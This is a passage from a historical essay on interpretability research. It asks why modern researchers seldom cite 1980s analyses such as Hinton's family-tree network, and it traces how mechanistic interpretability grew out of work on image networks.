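Hinton's network does resemble a modern language model. Both start from a separate code for each item, learn a list of numbers for it, and use later layers to compute an answer from those numbers. One can also read each family fact as a three-word sentence, such as "Colin has-aunt Jennifer", with the last word missing.

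"Next word" is a later description of the 1986 network's task. The network had separate input units for people and relations, so it didn't need to handle word order. It was meant to turn on the units for both of Colin's aunts at once, whereas a language model divides its probability between possible continuations. It also had nothing like the attention mechanism that lets the words in a transformer affect one another's vectors. The resemblance is therefore weaker evidence that language models descend from Hinton's work than the paper by Bengio and colleagues, who named that work as a source before anyone knew how successful language models would become. Hinton's retelling came afterwards, and he has an obvious stake in the story.

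Accounts of Hinton's Nobel lecture, which is sometimes mentioned as another retelling, emphasise a different part of his career. He gave the lecture in Stockholm on 8 December 2024 (Nobel Prize Outreach, *Geoffrey Hinton*, 2024). The University of Toronto reports that he described how he and Sejnowski found a new use for Hopfield networks, which store patterns and can restore them from incomplete versions. The blog post *Geoffrey Hinton's 2024 Nobel Prize Lecture* summarises the lecture as a path from Hopfield networks through Boltzmann machines to modern deep learning. Boltzmann machines, which Hinton and Sejnowski developed together, also have hidden units, but they learn by a different method from the family-tree network.

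### Why interpretability researchers seldom looked back

The usual explanation is that neural networks fell out of favour in machine learning from the mid-1990s. Later papers support this indirectly by describing "renewed interest" in the networks, which implies that interest had faded. Zeiler and Fergus use the phrase for image networks and attribute the renewal to larger data sets, faster processors and better training methods. Karpathy and colleagues use it for recurrent networks.

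However, work on the insides of networks continued through the decline. Mueller and colleagues list programs from 1990 to 2002 that automatically turned trained networks into rules or decision trees. The decline also cannot explain why people who came back to neural networks remembered only some of the old literature. Zeiler and Fergus cite the 1989 paper by Yann LeCun and colleagues on reading handwritten digits, and Karpathy and colleagues cite a 1985 report on back-propagation. Both groups cited the sources of their training methods and network designs, but not the early papers that described what had formed inside networks.

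The finding may have been forgotten partly because the analyses belonged to a debate about the mind. Elman published his 1990 paper in *Cognitive Science*, and Hinton presented the family trees at a conference of the Cognitive Science Society. Much of the later argument, including Clark's on competence theories and Marcus's on training space, concerned what human thought is like. An engineer who wanted a better image classifier had little reason to follow it. This explanation is plausible, but it is a conjecture about what people read, and the places of publication only partly support it. The family-tree diagram also appeared in *Nature*, in one of the best-known papers on neural networks, and Elman published his 1991 paper in *Machine Learning*.

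The criticisms of 1994 are a weaker explanation. Thornton and Kolen gave good reasons to distrust cluster analysis, and they may have discouraged some of their contemporaries from using it. But if they had persuaded later researchers to set the early results aside, one would expect those researchers to cite Thornton or Kolen, and none of the four reference lists in the table includes either. Later researchers also had to relearn the critics' main lesson when they ran into trouble over baselines for probes. Interpretability researchers seem to have forgotten the objections along with the results.

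The view that the early tasks were too small to seem relevant has more documentary support. Mueller and colleagues explain that researchers could interpret the early networks by hand because those networks were small or had been pruned. As networks grew, the extracted rules became too numerous for anyone to understand. Hinton trained his network on 100 questions, whereas Zeiler and Fergus trained theirs for about 12 days on 1.3 million images in 1,000 categories. Karpathy and colleagues acknowledged that earlier researchers had studied long-term memory in recurrent networks, but only "in toy settings", and gave this as a reason to examine real text.

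Network size may explain why nobody reused the old methods, but it does not fully explain the missing citations, because small networks later became respectable again. Elhage and colleagues built much of their case for superposition on deliberately tiny networks. In one experiment, they trained networks with five hidden units to represent ten features. They trained 1,000 copies for each setting and displayed the weights of the one with the lowest error. Hinton's 1986 paper took a similar approach, but without the 1,000 copies.

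Researchers' questions had also changed. In the 1980s it was worth showing that a network could form sensible features. Mueller and colleagues describe how, after 2012, researchers stopped building a new network for each study and began to share a few large ones trained by others. Researchers then wanted to know what those particular networks had learned. The family trees study offered little help with that, and people who already assumed that networks form features had no need to cite early evidence. Mueller and colleagues document the change in practice, but its effect on citations is an inference.

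The image researchers also had better tools for their purpose. To show what activated a unit, Zeiler and Fergus set all the other activities in its layer to zero and ran the network's operations backwards to the pixels. The resulting pictures could show, for example, that a unit responded to the grass behind several different objects. Zeiler and Fergus also used the pictures to find faults in the first two layers of a leading network. After they changed the design, the share of images for which the right answer was not among the network's five best guesses fell from 18.1 to 16.5 per cent. The early cluster trees had no comparable practical success to attract engineers.

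Mechanistic interpretability grew out of this work on images. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed to find meaningful algorithms in a network's weights by studying the connections between its neurons, which also fairly describes what Hinton had attempted. Chris Olah, who coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", has explained that he wanted to distinguish this work from saliency maps, which mark the pixels that matter most to a classifier. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote his recollection that a senior colleague had dismissed all interpretability research because of saliency maps. The name was therefore meant to distinguish the work from the methods of the 2010s, and had nothing to do with the analyses of the 1980s.

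The new community then turned to language models without engaging much with the people who already studied them. Many of its members came from outside language research, or from outside machine learning, and had joined because they worried about dangerous AI. Until mid-2023 they published mostly on blogs and forums, where established researchers often did not see their work. Those researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing existing methods, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) also records this complaint.

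The newer community's failure to cite the older one is the best-documented case of interpretability researchers overlooking earlier work, but the overlooked work dates from the late 2010s. One critic whom Saphra and Wiegreffe quote objected that a paper had ignored research from "the past ~5 years". Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote their history partly to correct such gaps, yet they left out everything about artificial neural networks before 2013. The split between the two communities shows how easily a new group can miss an older literature, but it cannot fully explain the neglect of the 1980s, since the older group seldom cited that period either.

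The two groups have since begun to mix. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) has authors from Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as academic authors such as Atticus Geiger, who presented causal tests of language networks at a 2020 workshop for language researchers.
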